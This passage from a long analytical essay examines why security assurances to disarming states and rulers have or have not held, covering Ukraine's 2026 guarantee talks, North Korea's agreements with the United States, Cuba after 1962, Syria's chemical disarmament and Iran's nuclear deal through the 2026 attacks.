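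By November the United States was offering an arrangement modelled on Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Article 5 lets each ally decide whether to use force. The "Article 5-like" version is even vaguer, because it does not establish who would respond or how. American negotiators have privately ruled out troops or bases in Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026). Zelensky told allies that he did not understand what the American commitments would mean without troops or bases. He also wants the guarantees to last for decades, well beyond Donald Trump's presidency.

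European governments are proposing more. After a summit in Berlin on 19 November, French president Emmanuel Macron said the plan allowed for a European force in Ukraine once a lasting ceasefire was in place. UA.News' *European leaders have identified the best guarantee of security for Ukraine* (2026) adds that this force would deter a new attack and stay away from the front line. The governments still have to settle who would send troops and what those troops would do if Russia attacked.

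If these offers became binding, they would differ from the 1994 assurances in two important ways. Russia was one of the powers that gave the assurances in Budapest, whereas the new promises would come from other governments and be directed against Russia. The new promises would also include help against a conventional attack, with weapons and perhaps soldiers. They would still protect Ukraine and not its president, who would have to face the voters as Kravchuk did.

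Russia may nevertheless have a say in how strong the guarantees are. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said on 9 November that any guarantees would have to be acceptable to Moscow. Russia has publicly rejected both NATO-like guarantees and foreign troops, though one American official told the Kyiv Independent that in private Putin seemed more open to an Article 5-like arrangement. But a guarantee mild enough for Russia to accept might not deter it much.

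NATO membership would be the strongest guarantee available, and American negotiators have asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from the Donbas in exchange for it. Russia's deputy foreign minister said on 20 November that Ukrainian membership was unacceptable.

On 30 November Zelensky met in Kyiv with General Alexus Grynkewich, the American commander of NATO's forces in Europe. In a statement reproduced in Enikos' *Ζελένσκι* (2026), Zelensky said afterwards that they had discussed specific provisions, confirmed by both the American and European sides, and that the guarantees were taking on "a much more concrete form". He said Ukraine's negotiators still had to finish the details before he took them to Trump and Congress.

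## Why has North Korea not traded its weapons for security assurances?

Since 1993 the United States has joined five agreements or statements that offered North Korea some kind of security assurance. North Korea kept building nuclear warheads and now has dozens, while Ukraine, which received one such text, gave up all of its warheads.

There are three main explanations. Pyongyang may not believe American promises. It may believe them but find them useless, because the ruling Kim family is in more danger from its own people than from foreigners. Or it may want the weapons for purposes beyond survival, such as prestige or power over South Korea.

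### Five texts in 25 years

| Text | What the United States offered | What North Korea undertook | Order of steps | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, June 1993 | Assurances against force, including nuclear weapons, and non-interference in internal affairs | To suspend its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty for as long as it chose | Suspension at once, then more talks | Led to the 1994 deal. The North announced its withdrawal again in 2003 |
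| Agreed Framework, October 1994 | Two power reactors, 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year, steps towards normal relations and a formal assurance against nuclear weapons | To freeze its plutonium programme and later dismantle it | Freeze first, dismantlement as the new reactors neared completion | The freeze held until 2002. Nobody finished the reactors |
| Joint communiqué, October 2000 | No "hostile intent" | The same, in return | None | George W. Bush took office three months later and did not build on it |
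| Six-Party statement, September 2005 | No intention to attack or invade, respect for sovereignty and steps towards normal relations | To abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes | "Commitment for commitment, action for action" | The North tested a bomb in 2006, and the talks collapsed by 2009 |
| Singapore statement, June 2018 | Unspecified "security guarantees" | To work towards complete denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula | None | Talks stalled after the Hanoi summit of 2019 |

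All five are promises to a country, like the ones Ukraine received. The principle of non-interference in the *Joint Statement* of the United States and North Korea (1993) comes closest to protecting the ruling family, but neither government explained what would count as interference. Few of the texts had any means of enforcement. PA-X, a database of peace agreements, lists none for the Singapore statement.

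North Korea got little in 1993 that other countries did not already have. Its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was about to take effect, which gave its negotiator, Kang Sok Ju, some leverage. According to *VOA Note 13 the Joint Statement* (2008), an account of the talks, he bargained all day on 10 June and got only what the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, had offered that morning. The offer included a promise not to use nuclear weapons first while North Korea stayed in the treaty, but the United States had already made that promise to every member.

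In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, which accompanied the 1994 deal, Clinton (1994) personally promised the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Il, to "use the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors. But the promise covered power stations, not Kim's safety, and Congress controlled the money. Less than three weeks later, Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won control of both houses.

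The reactors fell years behind schedule. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The Bush administration confronted it in 2002, and the deal collapsed within months. Pauly notes that some scholars blame slow American progress in building the reactors, but adds that North Korea cheated anyway. It may have started the second programme as insurance because it doubted American promises, or because it had always meant to have a bomb.

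The *US DPRK Joint Communique 2000* bound either government even less. It followed a visit to Washington by Kim Jong Il's special envoy, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright travelled to Pyongyang later that month. Fifteen months later, Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil".

In the Six-Party Talks (2005), the United States, North Korea, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea tried to settle who should go first by matching each side's steps with steps by the other. But they left most of the steps undefined, and soon quarrelled over American financial measures and later over how to verify what North Korea had declared.

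### The "Libya model"

In March 2011, days after Western aircraft began bombing Qaddafi's forces, North Korea's foreign ministry said the United States had tricked Libya into disarming with promises of security and better relations, then attacked it. The statement is weak evidence that Libya influenced North Korea's decision to keep its weapons, because the North had already tested two nuclear bombs. A government that had already made that decision would have welcomed the argument anyway.

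Libya came up again in April 2018, while Donald Trump was preparing to meet Kim Jong Un, Kim Jong Il's son and successor. John Bolton, who had known nothing of the secret Libyan talks in 2003, was now Trump's national security adviser. He said in a television interview that he had the Libya model of 2003 and 2004 in mind, meaning that North Korea would disarm quickly and completely before receiving most of the rewards. Kim Kye Gwan, a North Korean vice foreign minister, rejected the comparison because Libya had been at an early stage of nuclear development, while his country already had nuclear weapons. He threatened to reconsider the summit.

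Trump rejected the Libya model on 17 May, but he seemed to think it referred to the 2011 war. He said that Libya had been devastated and that something similar would probably happen without a deal with Kim. With a deal, he said, Kim would stay in his country and run it, with strong protections, and it would be very rich.

Leaders rarely speak so openly about how a deal would benefit another ruler personally. The wealth Trump described would go to North Korea, and he did not say how much Kim could keep, but staying in power would benefit Kim himself. Qaddafi had to ask about his own survival, mostly in private, whereas Trump volunteered his offer in front of reporters.

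Trump's remarks also illustrate the assurance dilemma. He warned that Kim might meet Qaddafi's fate if he refused a deal. But rebels killed Qaddafi nearly eight years after he had agreed to disarm, so the example also gave Kim good reason to distrust a deal.

Vice President Mike Pence repeated the warning a few days later, and a North Korean official responded with insults. Trump cancelled the summit, then reinstated it after about a week. In the Singapore statement of 12 June, he promised security guarantees to "the DPRK" but did not mention Kim staying in power.

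### Why the Hanoi summit failed

Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi in February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, which produced plutonium and enriched uranium. In return, he wanted relief from sanctions that the UN Security Council had imposed in 2016 and 2017.

North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, described the sanctions relief the North wanted as partial, since it covered only five of eleven sanctions resolutions and only the parts that hurt civilians. The Americans thought it was nearly all the relief that mattered, in exchange for only part of the nuclear programme. They knew of facilities outside Yongbyon and wanted a broader deal. Pauly says Trump's negotiators also offered aid and investment if the North agreed to denuclearise. The summit ended early without an agreement.

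The two leaders therefore disagreed mainly over how much of the programme North Korea would give up for how much sanctions relief. Ri said afterwards that security guarantees mattered more to North Korea, but that it had asked for sanctions relief because it thought Washington would find military measures harder to take. If he was telling the truth, the North Koreans did not ask for what they wanted most because they did not expect to get it. But he may have been trying to make a demand for money look more respectable. The summit did not test whether Kim would have given up the whole programme for a security guarantee he believed.

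### A nuclear law and a Russian guarantee

Kim has since strengthened protections that do not depend on an American promise. A September 2022 law allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its leadership or nuclear command, or if it judges such an attack imminent. The law also provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. Pauly suggests that this may mean "pre-delegation", in which officers are authorized in advance to fire without a new order from the top.

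The law threatens retaliation for an attempt to kill Kim, which none of the five American texts did. It does not cover a coup or a popular revolt. If Pauly's reading is right, the law may even put Kim at some risk, because a ruler who fears his generals has reason not to let them launch nuclear weapons without him.

Kim also has a promise from Russia. In June 2024 he and Vladimir Putin signed a treaty that requires each country to give military and other help without delay if an armed invasion puts the other in a state of war. Washington has never offered Pyongyang a positive guarantee like this, and Kim did not have to give up any warheads to get it.

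The treaty refers to each country's own laws and to the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, so Russia would have some room to decide what to do. It also does not commit Russia to rescue Kim from his own people. A promise from Moscow did not stop the United States from bombing Qaddafi's Libya in 1986. But Kim has done more than Qaddafi did to make himself useful to Moscow. He has sent weapons and troops for Russia's war against Ukraine, according to AP's *North Korean leader Kim Jong Un arrives in Beijing* (2026).

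That usefulness may not last. Experts told AP that Kim wants more economic cooperation with China to prepare for the end of the war. China already accounted for about 98% of North Korea's official trade in 2025.

### Trump's offers and Kim's terms in 2026

At the Workers' Party congress in February 2026, Kim set two conditions for better relations with the United States. It would have to drop what he considers its hostility and respect the status that the North's constitution gives the country. The North had written its nuclear status into its constitution in 2023. Park Won-gon, a professor of North Korean studies at Ewha Womans University, interprets Kim's terms as a demand for recognition as a nuclear state. He thinks Kim also wants an end to American exercises with South Korea and to visits by major American weapons systems.

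Under earlier agreements, North Korea was supposed to give up its weapons in return for security and better relations. Kim Jong Un now wants better relations while keeping the weapons. In June his sister, Kim Yo Jong, called the American goal of denuclearisation an "anachronistic dream", as Hyung-jin Kim (2026) reported in *North Korea calls the US push for its denuclearization 'anachronistic dream'*.

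Trump nevertheless made overtures to Kim. On 16 August he sharply reduced the annual exercises with South Korea, saying that they could send a hostile signal. Three days later he predicted that he would meet Kim before the end of the year, but declined to discuss whether denuclearisation was still the goal. A senior official said on 18 September that Trump was ready to talk by telephone or in person. But complete denuclearisation remained an aim in official American documents, so Kim had to decide whether the president or the documents better reflected American policy.

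American officials also discussed a compromise before Trump's trip to China in November, according to Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Mỹ Trump phủ nhận chuyện bị lãnh đạo Triều Tiên*. They considered a statement that would not recognise North Korea's nuclear status but would no longer mention the demand to disarm. In return, they would seek limits on nuclear and missile tests.

On 4 November, Kim Yo Jong said that dialogue remained an option but was not necessarily in North Korea's interest, and that Pyongyang had no reason to talk unless Washington gave up its hostility. *N. Korea says dialogue with US option but not must* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that her examples of this hostility included the renewed commitment of the United States, Japan and South Korea to denuclearisation. She also complained that the FBI had blamed North Korea for stealing more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency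 exchange Binance.

Moon Chung-in, a South Korean scholar quoted in *Chances of Trump-Kim meeting at APEC grow slim* (Yi, 2026), said that to prepare for a summit, Washington would need to appoint an envoy, make preliminary contacts and agree on an agenda, and that none of this seemed to be happening. He also pointed to North Korea's distrust since the Hanoi summit and its need for concrete incentives.

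Trump left Shenzhen on 19 November without seeing Kim. He and the Chinese and Russian leaders had promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint declaration did not mention North Korea, according to Euronews' *Trump leaves China without meeting Kim Jong-un as trilateral summit raises concerns* (2026). Trump blamed a crowded schedule in an NBC interview cited in Excélsior's *Trump aplaza una vez más su cita con Kim Jong Un*. The Wall Street Journal, however, had reported that North Korea's UN mission returned a letter from him unopened. Trump denied that Kim had ignored him and said denuclearisation would be a key subject of any future talks, according to Jang's *Trump denies Kim snub as he signals openess to talks*.

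Kim replied indirectly by touring nuclear sites on 25 November. According to Focus' *Кім Чен Ин заговорив про оголошення війни* (2026), he said that anyone who denied North Korea's nuclear status would be trying to force it to abandon its constitution and social system, and that he would treat this as an open declaration of war. If he means it, he sees a request to disarm as an attempt to change the regime, so the request cannot be paired with a promise to leave the regime alone.

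China did not publicly ask for such a concession. During Kim's state visit to Beijing in early December, Xi Jinping said that China stood firmly behind North Korea's socialist cause "under the leadership of General Secretary Kim". He also praised Kim's efforts to strengthen the party's unified leadership, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *No mention of denuclearization, Korean Peninsula in Kim's state visit to China*. Xi endorsed Kim by name, which the Americans never did in writing, but he did not promise to protect him from a coup or revolt.

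North Korean state media said that Kim and Xi had agreed to defend their countries' sovereignty and security together, according to The Korea Times' *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026). This did not amount to Chinese acceptance of North Korea's nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (2026) reports that a senior South Korean official said on 3 December that China had never used language recognising the North as a nuclear weapons state. Kim returned home the next day, and early reports, including Zwirko's *Kim Jong Un returns to North Korea after four-day state visit* (2026), show no public sign that a date had been set for a meeting with Trump.

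### Can Pyongyang believe the Americans?

North Korea has good reasons to doubt American assurances. Bush did not build on what Clinton had begun, and Trump withdrew from the Iranian nuclear deal five weeks before he promised Kim security guarantees in Singapore. Pauly argues that Iran then refused a new bargain because it expected more American duplicity. The war with Iran in 2026 is unlikely to have reassured Kim.

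American demands may add to the doubt. Pauly points out that a government deterring North Korea implicitly promises not to strike unless the North strikes first. Threatening to punish the North for keeping its weapons undermines that promise. He thinks displays of the ability to kill the North's leaders are especially dangerous, because they encourage those leaders to fire early. Kim cannot be sure that Washington and Seoul have no plan to overthrow him, even if officials there consider it obvious.

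However, distrust doesn't explain why Kim has become less interested in American promises. If he wanted to trade his weapons for a believable guarantee, we would expect him to ask for a treaty, a vote in Congress or steps that are hard to reverse. He is currently asking Washington to accept the weapons instead. He may have given up on guarantees after so many disappointments, or he may now prefer the bomb to even a good guarantee.

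### Is the main danger inside North Korea?

Andrei Lankov, a Russian historian of North Korea who teaches in Seoul, thinks that the ruling elite has good reason to fear its own population. In *The Real North Korea* (2013), he argues that the regime depends on isolation because South Korea is so much richer. When China's leaders opened their economy, their people had no obvious alternative state to join. If North Koreans learned more about the South and feared their government less, they might demand unification, as East Germans did. The North's elite could then lose its power and property, and perhaps face trial.

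A foreign promise not to invade would not protect the regime from a revolt. Nuclear weapons would not prevent one either, but Lankov argues that they can deter outsiders from helping the rebels, as Western governments helped Qaddafi's opponents. In principle, the United States and South Korea could promise to stay out of a North Korean uprising. But they would find that promise as hard to keep as Western governments would have found a similar promise in Libya, and South Korea's constitution claims the whole peninsula as the country's territory.

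If Lankov is right, a guarantee might fail even if Kim trusted it completely, because it would add too little to his chance of staying in power.

North Korea has nonetheless asked for sanctions relief and more trade, which would bring in foreign goods and probably some information. Kim may believe he can control this, especially if most of the trade is with China. He may also think poverty is a greater danger to him than limited openness. Fear of his people therefore gives him a reason to reject some kinds of economic opening, but not every reward.

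### Normal relations as the real protection

Defenders of the earlier negotiations object that nobody expected North Korea to give up its bombs for a promise alone. *A dangerous acquiescence*, a letter published in a journal on nuclear proliferation after the Singapore summit, calls it unfair to describe the American plan as such a trade. The plan was to improve relations gradually until the United States no longer had a reason to overthrow the regime. The 1994 deal combined a negative assurance with billions of dollars in energy aid and normal diplomatic relations.

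This is a serious reply to the commitment problem, because a government that trades with North Korea, keeps an embassy there and no longer considers it an enemy has less reason to attack, even if the balance of power shifts. The letter also points out that disarmament would not leave the North defenceless. Its artillery threatens roughly 20 million people in and around Seoul, and China might intervene against an attempt to change the regime. Nor could anyone be sure that a country that had built nuclear weapons had surrendered all of them, since the plutonium for a small arsenal would fit under a dining-room table.

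Uncertainty about whether Kim had kept some bombs hidden could protect him after a deal, but it could also spoil the deal. American officials who suspected hidden bombs might delay sanctions relief or demand more inspections, and Kim might take this as proof that they never meant to keep their word.

The harder problem is that normal relations may threaten the regime. The letter acknowledges that North Korea is totalitarian and responsible for gross human rights abuses, but suggests that totalitarian regimes can become merely authoritarian. An American diplomat might welcome this as a modest improvement, but if Lankov is right, Kim would see it as the start of his regime's collapse. Normal relations, meant to ease his distrust of Washington, would then weaken his hold on power at home.

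The letter ends with an admission that there is no reason to be confident that North Korea will give up its weapons, though there is a case for continuing to try.

### Weapons for more than survival

The weapons may also give Kim benefits that a guarantee of survival could not replace. They bring him meetings with American presidents and status at home. They may also help him intimidate South Korea, win concessions from it or weaken its alliance with the United States. On his November tour, Kim ordered wider use of tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons, citing how close his main adversary is.

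Park suggests that North Korea wants to follow India and Pakistan, which faced American sanctions after their nuclear tests but were eventually accepted in practice as nuclear powers. He also thinks Kim might trade away missiles that can reach the United States while keeping those aimed at South Korea, Japan and Guam. Lee (2026), in *What Draws Trump to Kim Jong Un?*, expects Trump to accept something similar because he values the meeting itself. Kim would give up less in such a deal than in full disarmament, but it would leave South Korea exposed.

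Some of this behaviour fits a purely defensive aim. South Korea and the United States have much stronger conventional forces, and a larger arsenal is harder to destroy in a surprise attack. Hongyu Zhang and Kevin Wang, whose article prompted *A dangerous acquiescence*, argue that nuclear weapons are the North's cheapest way to balance against its enemies. They conclude that long-range missiles are less essential for this, so Kim might bargain them away. If he were willing to, that would not prove he had ambitions beyond survival.

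### What evidence would separate the explanations?

The best test of North Korea's distrust would be a much more believable offer. The United States could ratify a treaty, lift some sanctions first and let the North keep part of its capability until later stages. If Kim then gave up weapons in proportion, distrust was probably a large part of the problem. No American government has combined all of these steps in one offer. Trump reduced the exercises in August 2026, but this was a weak test because he or his successor could restore them the following year.

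The rewards Kim was willing to accept could show how much he fears his own people. If he took fuel, cash and trade through state companies but refused foreign journalists, independent aid workers and contact with South Koreans, that would suggest he worried about openness even when it came with money. If he accepted those contacts too, Lankov's explanation would look weaker.

To test whether Kim has aims beyond survival, we would need to know what he does once he feels reasonably safe. The Russian treaty offers a partial test. Kim gained a powerful ally's promise of help against invasion but continued to expand his arsenal. We would expect that if he wanted the weapons for other reasons, but also if he doubted that Russia would fight for him or feared a revolt that the treaty does not cover. A threat to use tactical weapons to win territory or money from South Korea would be stronger evidence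 of wider aims.

The answer may also have changed over time. Distrust is a more plausible explanation for the 1990s, when North Korea accepted a freeze while keeping a secret alternative, than for 2026, when Kim Jong Un refuses to discuss disarmament. A promise that might have been enough in 1994 could be far too little now, because Kim would be giving up a working arsenal of about 60 warheads, by Tiền Phong's estimate, while his father, Kim Jong Il, would have given up a programme that might have produced a few bombs.

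## Have such promises lasted in Cuba, Syria and Iran?

North Korea kept its weapons, so its history can't show whether an American assurance would have lasted after it disarmed. Under other bargains, the Soviet Union took its nuclear missiles out of Cuba in 1962, Syria handed over its declared chemical weapons in 2013 and 2014, and Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

The rulers fared differently. Fidel Castro of Cuba died of natural causes at 90, Syrian rebels drove out Bashar al-Assad, and an American-Israeli attack killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. But only the Cuban bargain included an American promise not to invade, and that promise was not made to Castro.

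### Kennedy's promise to Khrushchev

President John F. Kennedy was trying to overthrow Castro well before the missiles arrived. CIA-trained exiles tried and failed at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. That November the administration decided on Operation Mongoose, a covert programme to remove Castro's government, as the State Department's *Bay of Pigs* recounts.

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the missile crisis, Kennedy offered the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a deal. The Soviet Union would remove the missiles under UN supervision, with safeguards against bringing them back. Once those arrangements were in place, the United States would end its naval blockade and give assurances against an invasion of Cuba. Kennedy also secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

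Pauly thinks the promise about Cuba mattered more than the missiles in Turkey. He cites research in Russian archives showing that Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's letter without the trade, although he acknowledges that most scholars see the crisis differently.

Khrushchev accepted without consulting Castro. Soviet embassy reports published by the Wilson Center describe the Cuban leaders' anger and the difficult talks in which the Soviet envoy Anastas Mikoyan tried to win them over. Castro announced five conditions of his own, listed in History in Pieces' *Castro Five Points*. He wanted the United States to end its economic pressure, subversion, "pirate attacks" and intrusions into Cuban air and waters, and to leave its naval base at Guantánamo. These demands covered most of the dangers he faced other than invasion.

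Kennedy's conditions were never met, because Castro refused to let UN inspectors into Cuba. The Soviets let American forces check the departing missiles at sea, but this did not show that missiles would never return. Kennedy then had second thoughts about a formal promise, fearing that it would make Cuba an "invulnerable base", according to Deseret News' *Documents show JFK retreated from his pledge not to invade Cuba*. Documents from the Wilson Center show that the negotiations in effect ended when Kennedy met a Soviet deputy foreign minister on 9 January 1963, still without a signed agreement.

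The promise also did not cover covert attacks. In November 1962 Kennedy said publicly that his efforts against Castro's government, other than an invasion, would continue. He approved a new sabotage campaign in 1963, and the CIA kept plotting to kill Castro. Kennedy had therefore offered Castro some protection from a foreign attack but none from a revolt with foreign help.

### The 1970 reaffirmation

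In August 1970 a Soviet diplomat asked whether the understanding still held, and Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, confirmed that it did. Nixon's staff called the understanding "implicit" and "never formally buttoned down" in a memo that the State Department later published.

That same week, the administration was trying to stop a Cuban exile operation at sea. One official suggested buzzing the exiles with an aircraft to frighten them away, and the Coast Guard sent a cutter to escort a Soviet tanker, according to documents in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*. The American government could evidently restrain the exiles when it wanted to.

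The Soviets then seemed to be building a base for missile submarines at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's southern coast. Washington objected that this would break the understanding. On 10 October a Soviet submarine support ship left the port, and the Pentagon took this as a sign that the Soviets were probably not building a base, according to a note to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a member of Nixon's staff, told Kissinger in *Memorandum From Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council Staff* that whatever the Soviets had been doing there "has evaporated or is in process of doing so".

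The episode helps explain why such a loose promise lasted. Moscow could always send missiles or submarines back, so the United States was still getting something in return. In Libya, by contrast, the Americans had flown out the most important equipment within weeks, leaving Qaddafi little to withhold.

### What kept the Americans out of Cuba?

The pledge was one of several reasons for the United States not to invade Cuba during the Cold War, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. An invasion would have killed Soviet soldiers stationed on the island, and Moscow could have retaliated in Berlin. American troops might also have faced a long occupation.

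After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it could no longer protect Castro or complain about a broken promise, yet no American president invaded Cuba. Soviet power therefore can't fully explain why the United States held back. The pledge may have had some influence as a habit of policy, but it seems more important that an invasion wasn't worth the risk. Without Soviet backing, Cuba posed little military danger, and a war could have sent large numbers of refugees to Florida.

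Cuba therefore offers only modest support for trusting an enemy's promise. The pledge let Khrushchev retreat in 1962 while claiming he had saved Cuba, and it gave both governments a rule to cite in 1970. But nobody tested it under the conditions that led to Qaddafi's fall, when a large revolt made intervention look easy and morally urgent.

### Washington's policy on Cuba in late 2026

The restraint now looks less secure. In January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Washington then cut off Venezuelan oil to Cuba, threatened tariffs on other suppliers and imposed more sanctions. But ten months later Cuba's government was still firmly in power, Averre (2026) reported in *Trump's Cuban Revolution is stuck in limbo*.

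American officials say they want Cuba to open its economy and political system, which could include removing President Miguel Díaz-Canel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s ‘Maximum Pressure’ Campaign on Cuba, Explained*. On 23 October Secretary of State Marco Rubio urged Cubans who wanted change to work discreetly with the CIA. According to El Comercio's *Cuba bajo presión de Trump* (2026) ("Cuba under pressure from Trump"), Trump said that navy ships would stop near Cuba after the war with Iran, Cuban officials would then put their hands up, and he would send Rubio to close the deal.

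On 12 November Trump said he wanted to settle the Cuban question before leaving office in January 2029. Asked about military intervention, he said he would consider it but gave no plan or conditions, according to Infobae's *Intervención militar, embargo y sanciones* (2026) ("Military intervention, embargo and sanctions"). Earlier that week, Díaz-Canel had said Cuba's future would never be decided "from the north". Trump evidently does not think Kennedy's promise to the Soviet Union rules out an invasion.

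However, he may not want to remove the whole regime. *Washington's Approach to Cuba* (Vargas, 2026) reported in August, drawing on the *New York Times*, that the administration was looking for Cuban officials who might cooperate in a transition. Something similar happened in Venezuela, where Maduro's deputy stayed in charge and gave Washington extensive control over oil fields. An offer like this could protect officials who abandon their president, but it would also give the president a new reason to distrust them.

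### Syria's chemical disarmament

Assad made his bargain during a civil war. In August 2013 a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, and President Barack Obama threatened air strikes. In September the United States and Russia agreed that Syria would declare its chemical weapons and let international inspectors oversee their destruction. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the UN Security Council endorsed the plan in Resolution 2118.

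Assad gained a reprieve from the threatened strikes, but the United States did not promise that he could stay in power. Obama had said in 2011 that Assad should step aside. Washington treated that demand as separate from its demand about chemical weapons and kept it after the deal, while continuing to help Syrian rebels. In the same resolution, the Council also endorsed a plan for a transitional government with full executive powers.

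Syria shipped out about 1,300 tons of declared chemicals by June 2014, but Assad had not given up everything. International investigators later found that his forces had dropped chlorine on several towns and used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Trump responded by firing 59 cruise missiles at an air base. A year later, after a chemical attack in Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck sites linked to the weapons programme. The strikes punished Assad but were not meant to overthrow him. Because he had broken his side of the bargain, the strikes are poor evidence that the United States would attack a ruler who complied.

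Assad relied much more on his allies than on any American restraint. The Russian air force entered the war on his side in 2015, and Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah supplied fighters. By late 2024 Russia was preoccupied with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham took Damascus on 8 December after an offensive of less than two weeks, and Assad fled to Russia.

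It is hard to blame Assad's fall on disarmament, because he ruled for eleven years after the deal and still had some chemical weapons when he used sarin in 2017. Even a much firmer American promise not to attack would not have stopped the rebels.

### Help from allies is different

Castro and Assad each had a patron that wanted him to stay in power, which makes an ally's guarantee different from an enemy's assurance. The Soviet Union stood to lose a valuable ally if Castro fell, while the United States would have welcomed his fall. An ally can also station troops in a country, train with its army and share intelligence about plots, but an enemy that did the same would alarm the ruler it was trying to reassure.

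Alliances have discouraged nuclear weapons programmes, but bargains between enemies may not. Japan has no bomb and relies on American protection, but its leaders do not expect the United States to overthrow them. A ruler such as Khamenei would be seeking protection against the same government that was offering it.

### How the 2015 deal reassured Iran

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal mainly exchanged nuclear limits for sanctions relief. Pauly treats it as his best example of negotiators working around the assurance dilemma. By 2012 Iran faced severe pressure. Its crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, and the United States had publicised a bomb designed to reach deeply buried targets such as the enrichment plant at Fordow. But Khamenei doubted that concessions would end the pressure. In April 2015 he warned his officials not to trust the other side's promises, because "when they have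 achieved their objectives they will laugh at you."

The first difficulty was that the United States had been imposing sanctions on Iran since 1979 over missiles, terrorism and human rights as well as nuclear work, so a nuclear concession might bring no relief. The negotiators agreed to deal with the nuclear issue alone, then had to decide which sanctions counted as nuclear.

The sanctions on Iran's central bank were hard to negotiate. The United States and the European Union had officially emphasised the bank's role in money laundering, but Gary Samore, a former White House official, admitted that the sanctions were really aimed at the nuclear programme. The two sides compromised by keeping the money-laundering label while unfreezing the bank's foreign assets and reconnecting it to the international payments network. They also replaced the UN resolutions, which mixed nuclear and missile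 demands, with a new one. The text of the deal barred the United States from reimposing the same sanctions under another justification.

Congress was the second difficulty. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a later president could cancel the deal with "the stroke of a pen". Obama did not have the votes for a treaty, so he instead negotiated a law that gave Congress a limited time to reject the deal. Because he could veto a rejection, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to stop it. The Senate passed the law 98 to 1. The law protected the deal from the existing Congress but could not bind the next president.

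Israel might also have attacked during the talks. The Obama administration withheld the refuelling aircraft and heavy bombs that Israel would have needed, and showed Israel its own plans for a strike. Samore recalls that at one point a different American official visited Israel every week, because an attack during a visit would have been too embarrassing. By late 2012 the danger of an imminent Israeli strike seemed to have passed. Pauly thinks this helps explain why Iran began making concessions soon afterwards, though its worsening economy and the election of Hassan Rouhani as president in 2013 also encouraged concessions.

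Under the deal, Iran removed two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, redesigned a reactor and accepted intrusive inspections. Jake Sullivan, an American negotiator, recalls that the Iranians also asked for a promise that the United States would not attack, and he believes they wanted it to cover Israeli attacks too. They settled for a deal about sanctions. Obama had tried to persuade Tehran that he was not seeking regime change, but he did not guarantee the survival of Khamenei's regime.

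### The United States leaves the deal

Before taking office in 2017, Trump had called the agreement the "worst deal ever". He reluctantly kept it for a year, while his officials added demands about missiles and human rights. His first secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, spoke of a "peaceful transition" of Iran's government. In May 2018 Trump withdrew and reimposed nuclear sanctions, and his administration listed twelve demands that went well beyond the nuclear programme. Trump was able to quickly recombine issues that Obama had spent years separating.

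Pauly compares what happened next with the period before the deal. Iran had made concessions when its oil exports were down to just over a million barrels a day. Exports reached that level again in mid-2018 and fell below half a million in 2020, but this time Iran expanded its programme and eventually enriched uranium to 60%, far above the deal's 3.67% limit. The comparison supports his view that pressure fails without reassurance, but it isn't conclusive, since Iran may also have been waiting for a new American president or building leverage for later talks.

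When Joe Biden's administration tried to revive the deal in 2021, Iran asked for a written commitment that no future American government would abandon it. A senior American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make." The talks failed. Iran had asked for less than a promise to protect a ruler for life, and Washington still could not agree to it.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

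On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites while Iran was negotiating with the United States. American forces also bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, according to Dawn's *Israel, US bomb Iran* (2026). Trump refused to let Israel kill Khamenei during that war, as NDTV's *Trump Rejected Israel's Plan To Kill Iran's Khamenei Last Year* (2026) recounts, but his refusal did not protect Khamenei the next time.

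Around the new year, Iranian authorities suppressed one of the country's largest protest movements, and thousands of people died. Trump told the protesters that "help is on the way". Talks resumed in February 2026. Iran insisted on discussing only its nuclear programme, while the Americans also wanted limits on Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. According to Dawn, Oman, which was mediating, said on 27 February that Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium.

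The United States and Israel attacked the next day. They killed Khamenei and other senior officials, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). NDTV reported that the dead included the defence minister and four members of Khamenei's family.

Trump said the military aim was to remove threats from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. But he also told Iranians that "the hour of your freedom is at hand" and urged them to take over their government once the bombing ended. He offered Iran's soldiers and police "total immunity" if they laid down their arms and "certain death" if they did not. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said the campaign would create conditions for Iranians to cast off the regime, according to Long War Journal's *US and Israel launch military campaign against Iran* (2026).

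The offer of immunity was a private benefit for the people who kept the regime in power, not for its ruler. It was also hard to believe, because Trump could promise that American forces would spare a defecting officer, but he had no control over the courts of a future Iranian government or the officer's former comrades.

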